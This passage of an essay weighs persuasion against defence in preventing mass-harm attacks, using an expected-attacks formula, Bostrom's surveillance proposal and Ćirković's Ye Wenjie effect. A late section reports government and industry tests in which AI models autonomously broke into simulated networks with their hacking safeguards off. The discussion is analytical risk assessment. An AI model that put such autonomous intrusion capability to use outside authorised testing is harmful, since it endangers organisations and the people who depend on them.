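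Choosing which technology to develop first requires some idea of which inventions will be dangerous. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people can avoid the worst branches. He thinks this would be hard, but he also thinks sceptics have often been wrong about what is impossible. Such a map might also show attackers where to look, so its makers would have to be careful about publishing it.

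### A formula for comparing persuasion and defence

A simple formula can show how persuasion and defence compare. The expected number of successful attacks is

*N* × *m* × (1 − *b* × *r* × *s*) × *q*

where

- *N* is the number of people with access to a dangerous technology;
- *m* is the share of them who want to cause mass harm;
- *b* is the share of those whose aim depends on a false belief;
- *r* is the share of these mistaken people whom honest advice reaches;
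- *s* is the share of the people reached whom it persuades to give up the aim;
- *q* is the chance that a person who still wants to attack succeeds.

The bracketed term is the share of would-be attackers who remain after persuasion. It covers all the conditions for persuasion in the proposal for wise AI advisers. Whether someone consults and trusts the adviser affects *r*, and whether he changes his belief and acts on the change affects *s*.

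Different defensive measures change different parts of the formula:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Restricting access to dangerous materials, equipment or AI models | Fewer people have the means, so *N* falls |
| Screening people who apply to work with them | Fewer of those with access want mass harm, so *m* falls |
| Fixing software flaws, filtering air and guarding buildings | Fewer attempts succeed, so *q* falls |
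| Vaccines, medical treatment and backup systems | Attacks do less damage, which the formula doesn't count |

Bostrom gives examples of the first two. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines, and laboratories that handle dangerous discoveries could check job applicants more carefully.

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody knows the true values. Suppose a billion people have access to a technology, one in a million of them wants to use it for mass harm, and each of those thousand people has a 1% chance of success. Without persuasion, we should expect ten successful attacks.

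Suppose that 80% of the thousand have aims that depend on a false belief, and that an honest AI adviser reaches half of those people and persuades half of the people it reaches. Even that impressive result would remove only 20% of the would-be attackers (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) and leave eight expected attacks.

The chance of at least one successful attack hardly changes. If the attackers act independently, the chance of having none is about *e*^−*x*, where *x* is the expected number of attacks and *e* is roughly 2.718. This gives the following results:

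| Situation | Expected attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion or extra defence | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Moderate persuasion (*b* = 0.8, *r* = *s* = 0.5) | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| Everyone's aim depends on a mistake, and advice reforms 90% | 1 | 63% |
| Defence cuts *q* a hundredfold, with no persuasion | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| The same defence with moderate persuasion | 0.08 | 7.7% |

Even in the third case, where every malicious preference depends on an error and nine people in ten give it up, a successful attack is more likely than not. A hundredfold improvement in defence reduces the risk much further without changing anyone's mind. Two independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts would provide that improvement, though building them might be very expensive. Persuasion also helps more once the defences are good. In the last row, it reduces the chance of a successful attack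 by almost two percentage points, compared with a tiny fraction of a point without the extra defence.

The formula also shows when the source of malice matters. With moderate persuasion, the expected number of attacks would fall only from 8 to 7.5 if all the would-be attackers had mistaken aims, instead of 80% of them. Keeping *b* at 80% but reaching everyone, instead of half, would reduce the number to 6. Allowing only a million people access would reduce it to 0.01, even without persuasion.

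But the share of attackers whose aims rest on mistakes still limits what persuasion can do. If 20% of the attackers have made no relevant mistake, then even if everyone consulted a perfect adviser, we would still expect two attacks, with an 86% chance of at least one. So whether malice rests on mistakes matters more as advice gets better and reaches more people.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without assuming a success rate for the adviser. He thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only about 5% or 10%. We don't know whether a new weapon would take one attacker to devastate civilisation, or ten, or a hundred, or many more, and he treats each of these powers of ten as roughly equally likely. Reducing a thousand would-be attackers to 500 saves civilisation only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000. That interval covers about a third of one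 power of ten. If the possible range covers three to six powers of ten, the chance that the number needed falls in that interval is about 5% to 10%.

### When there is only one attacker to persuade

Persuasion is much more promising if only one person can use the weapon. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a ruler will use it, and an 80% chance that his aim depends on a false belief. He is certain to hear the adviser, which has a 50% chance of persuading him if he is mistaken. Persuasion then reduces the risk by 0.8 × 1 × 0.5, or 40%, so the chance of an attack falls from 10% to 6%.

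An equally persuasive adviser that reached all thousand of the earlier attackers would also remove 40% of the expected attacks, leaving six, but the chance of at least one would still be over 99%. The ruler and the thousand attackers are equally likely to be mistaken and equally easy to persuade, so the results differ only because there are a thousand attackers and one ruler.

Bostrom also thinks changing preferences is more useful when only a few states can do the damage. He imagines a world where nuclear weapons are easy to destroy in a surprise attack, so each side is tempted to strike first. That world would be much less alarming if the two sides were as friendly as Finland and Sweden. Persuasion could also help for a few years after the discovery of a dangerous technology, while only specialists in a few laboratories know how to use it.

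The assumption that the ruler hears the adviser may be too optimistic, since fanatics often don't want to learn anything that might change their minds and dictators can choose who advises them. Guards and background checks can stop someone working alone, but defence is harder against a ruler, who may command the guards. Part of the case for persuading rulers is therefore that the alternatives are worse.

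### Attackers who influence each other

The percentages above assume that each attacker succeeds or fails independently. But attackers may copy each other, use the same tools or exploit the same weakness. Suppose all thousand attackers rely on one method, which has a 1% chance of working for all of them and otherwise works for none. The expected number of successful attacks is still ten, but the chance of at least one is only 1%.

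This means that the expected number of attacks can be misleading by itself. It is no reason to relax, since a thousand simultaneous attacks would be far worse than ten spread over many years. Defences can also fail together if they all rely on the same software or AI model. One flaw could disable barriers that seemed separate, so a promised hundredfold improvement in defence might turn out to be only tenfold.

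Copying can also increase the number of people who want to attack. Bostrom expects more people to consider destroying a city once somebody has done it, because the idea would then be familiar everywhere. Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, modelled parts of his website and recording on earlier killers. If each successful attack inspires others, the formula underestimates the value of preventing the first one, whether a guard or an adviser prevents it.

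The formula also uses averages, which can hide differences between attackers. Suppose 900 of the thousand are incompetent and have no chance of success, while the other hundred each have a 10% chance. The average is still 1%, and we should still expect ten successful attacks. If an adviser persuades all 900 incompetent people and none of the others, it reforms 90% of the would-be attackers without reducing the risk. Something like this might happen if the best-prepared attackers were also the most careful to avoid an adviser that might report them.

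One disadvantage of relying on defence is that an attacker who fails can try again. If defences reduce the chance of success to 0.01% per attempt, someone who can make a hundred attempts still has almost a 1% chance overall, the same as before the defences improved. Defenders therefore need to catch attackers as well as stop their attacks.

### How AI is changing the balance in late 2026

AI could make attackers more capable without making anyone more malicious. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to help hostile groups work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but considers it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. In the formula, this would mean that *N* and *q* rise while *m* stays about the same.

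*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a test of whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

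Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. If an attack that used to require a skilled team now costs this little, far more people have the means to carry one out. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public using the ordinary version would probably find it much harder to attack a well-guarded company.

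Models have also improved in tests on real software and hardware. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls "elite".

Safeguards on the leading models don't help much if attackers can use other models instead. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. The gap was smaller in more recent tests, although AISI warns that these don't show whether open models will match the latest advances. If open models do match them, restricting access to the leading models may delay attackers by less than a year.

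Criminals are already using AI. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because of cheap and capable open models. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, so organisations could have fixed them earlier, and familiar precautions would still have helped.

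AI also helps defenders. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that AI allows people to find and fix software flaws "faster than ever". Horne said that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its central software in one month. Attackers can't use those flaws against people who have installed the updates. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) describes how the British government has also been exploring ways to use the most advanced models to defend its own networks.

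David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, nevertheless thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Martin (2026) summarises his reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking AI can easily check whether it has got in, so it can keep trying until something works. A defending AI often can't check whether it has made a system safer, and it works on systems that people are using, where a mistake might shut down the business it is protecting. A person therefore has to review what it does, which slows it down. Chismon thinks that researchers may be able to make automatic defence safe, but that organisations shouldn't wait for this.

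On this evidence, AI seems to have helped attackers more than defenders in computer security so far, though defenders may catch up as they fix old flaws. But most hackers want money or information, and breaking into a company's network is very different from killing thousands of people. The evidence is more relevant to mass harm when the networks control hospitals, water or electricity.

Biology may be different, because an attacker needs practical skill as well as information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This suggests that practical work was still a substantial barrier for beginners. But the models dated from mid-2025, and models have improved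 a great deal since. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help someone with laboratory training, who is presumably more dangerous to begin with.

### Cost and uneven protection

People have to pay for defences whether or not anybody attacks, so they are often tempted to economise. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A company that saves money on security may also not bear all the losses from an attack, since its customers and suppliers suffer too. Buterin's proposal to make the owners of hacked equipment liable would partly address this problem.

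Even if a wealthy country protects itself well, others may not be able to. An attacker can then choose a weaker target, or release a disease in a place with poor air filters and little testing. If the disease spreads easily, poor protection in one country endangers every other. Bostrom argues that when a single release could kill billions, every state needs adequate safeguards. Buterin's imagined vaccine partly addresses this, because any modern medical facility could make it from free instructions. But many places don't have such a facility, and someone would still have to pay for air filters.

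For some weapons, there may be no affordable defence. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear explosions. Building protective technology first doesn't help in the long run if the protection never becomes good enough, though it may gain some time.

### Surveillance

For threats like easy nukes, Bostrom thinks states might need to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" around their neck, with cameras and microphones that send recordings to an AI. If the AI detects something suspicious, it alerts an official, who can send the police. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

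Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people, because would-be mass killers are rare. Suppose a system watches a billion people, of whom a thousand are planning an attack, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about a million innocent people, or a thousand for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. The system would have to make a tenth as many mistakes to meet even that standard.

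Bostrom admits that such a system could also help despots prevent rebellions and let an intolerant majority persecute people who live differently. He takes no position on whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. But he thinks states may need to build the system before they know of a specific threat, since they might have only hours or days to act once someone publishes a dangerous discovery. People would then have to accept some risk of tyranny to be protected against a weapon that might never exist.

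Ćirković objects that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. He argues that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation isn't fixed, and that oppressive governments may increase it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance makes a society more oppressive, oppression radicalises more people, and the government responds with more surveillance.

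A novel can't show how often this happens, but the possibility is worth taking seriously. If surveillance halved each attacker's chance of success but doubled the number of attackers, the expected number of successful attacks would stay the same. Ćirković would rather limit the spread of totalitarian movements and help people leave extremism. He accepts that this won't reduce the number of would-be destroyers to zero, but he thinks it would delay disaster. He also suggests that many attacks need several people to work together, in which case reducing the number of attackers could help more than Bostrom expects.

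### Defences that frighten rivals

A defence can also make war more likely if it looks like preparation for an attack. Bostrom gives an example from the Cold War. Each superpower wanted to be sure it could strike back after a surprise attack, so that the other would have no reason to launch one. One way was to put missiles in fortified underground silos. But a country with enough of these missiles could also use them to destroy the other side's weapons first. Its rival couldn't be sure whether they were meant for retaliation or for a first strike, and might attack before it could be attacked. Submarines were more reassuring because they were very hard to find and destroy, so neither side could expect to win by attacking first.

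The militia leader who fears a raid could face the same problem. If he builds a wall that makes his village almost impossible to attack, he no longer has to fear his neighbours. But they may notice that he could now raid them without fear of retaliation. They could then develop the same fear that had made him want to attack, and theirs, unlike his, might be justified.

This danger is greatest when a defence protects only one side and makes attacking safer for it. Air filters in schools and hospitals seem unlikely to frighten anyone, but a secret vaccine might frighten a rival, because a government that had protected its own population could release the disease with less risk to itself. Publishing the vaccine would remove most of that advantage and would also protect the rival's people if anyone else released the disease.
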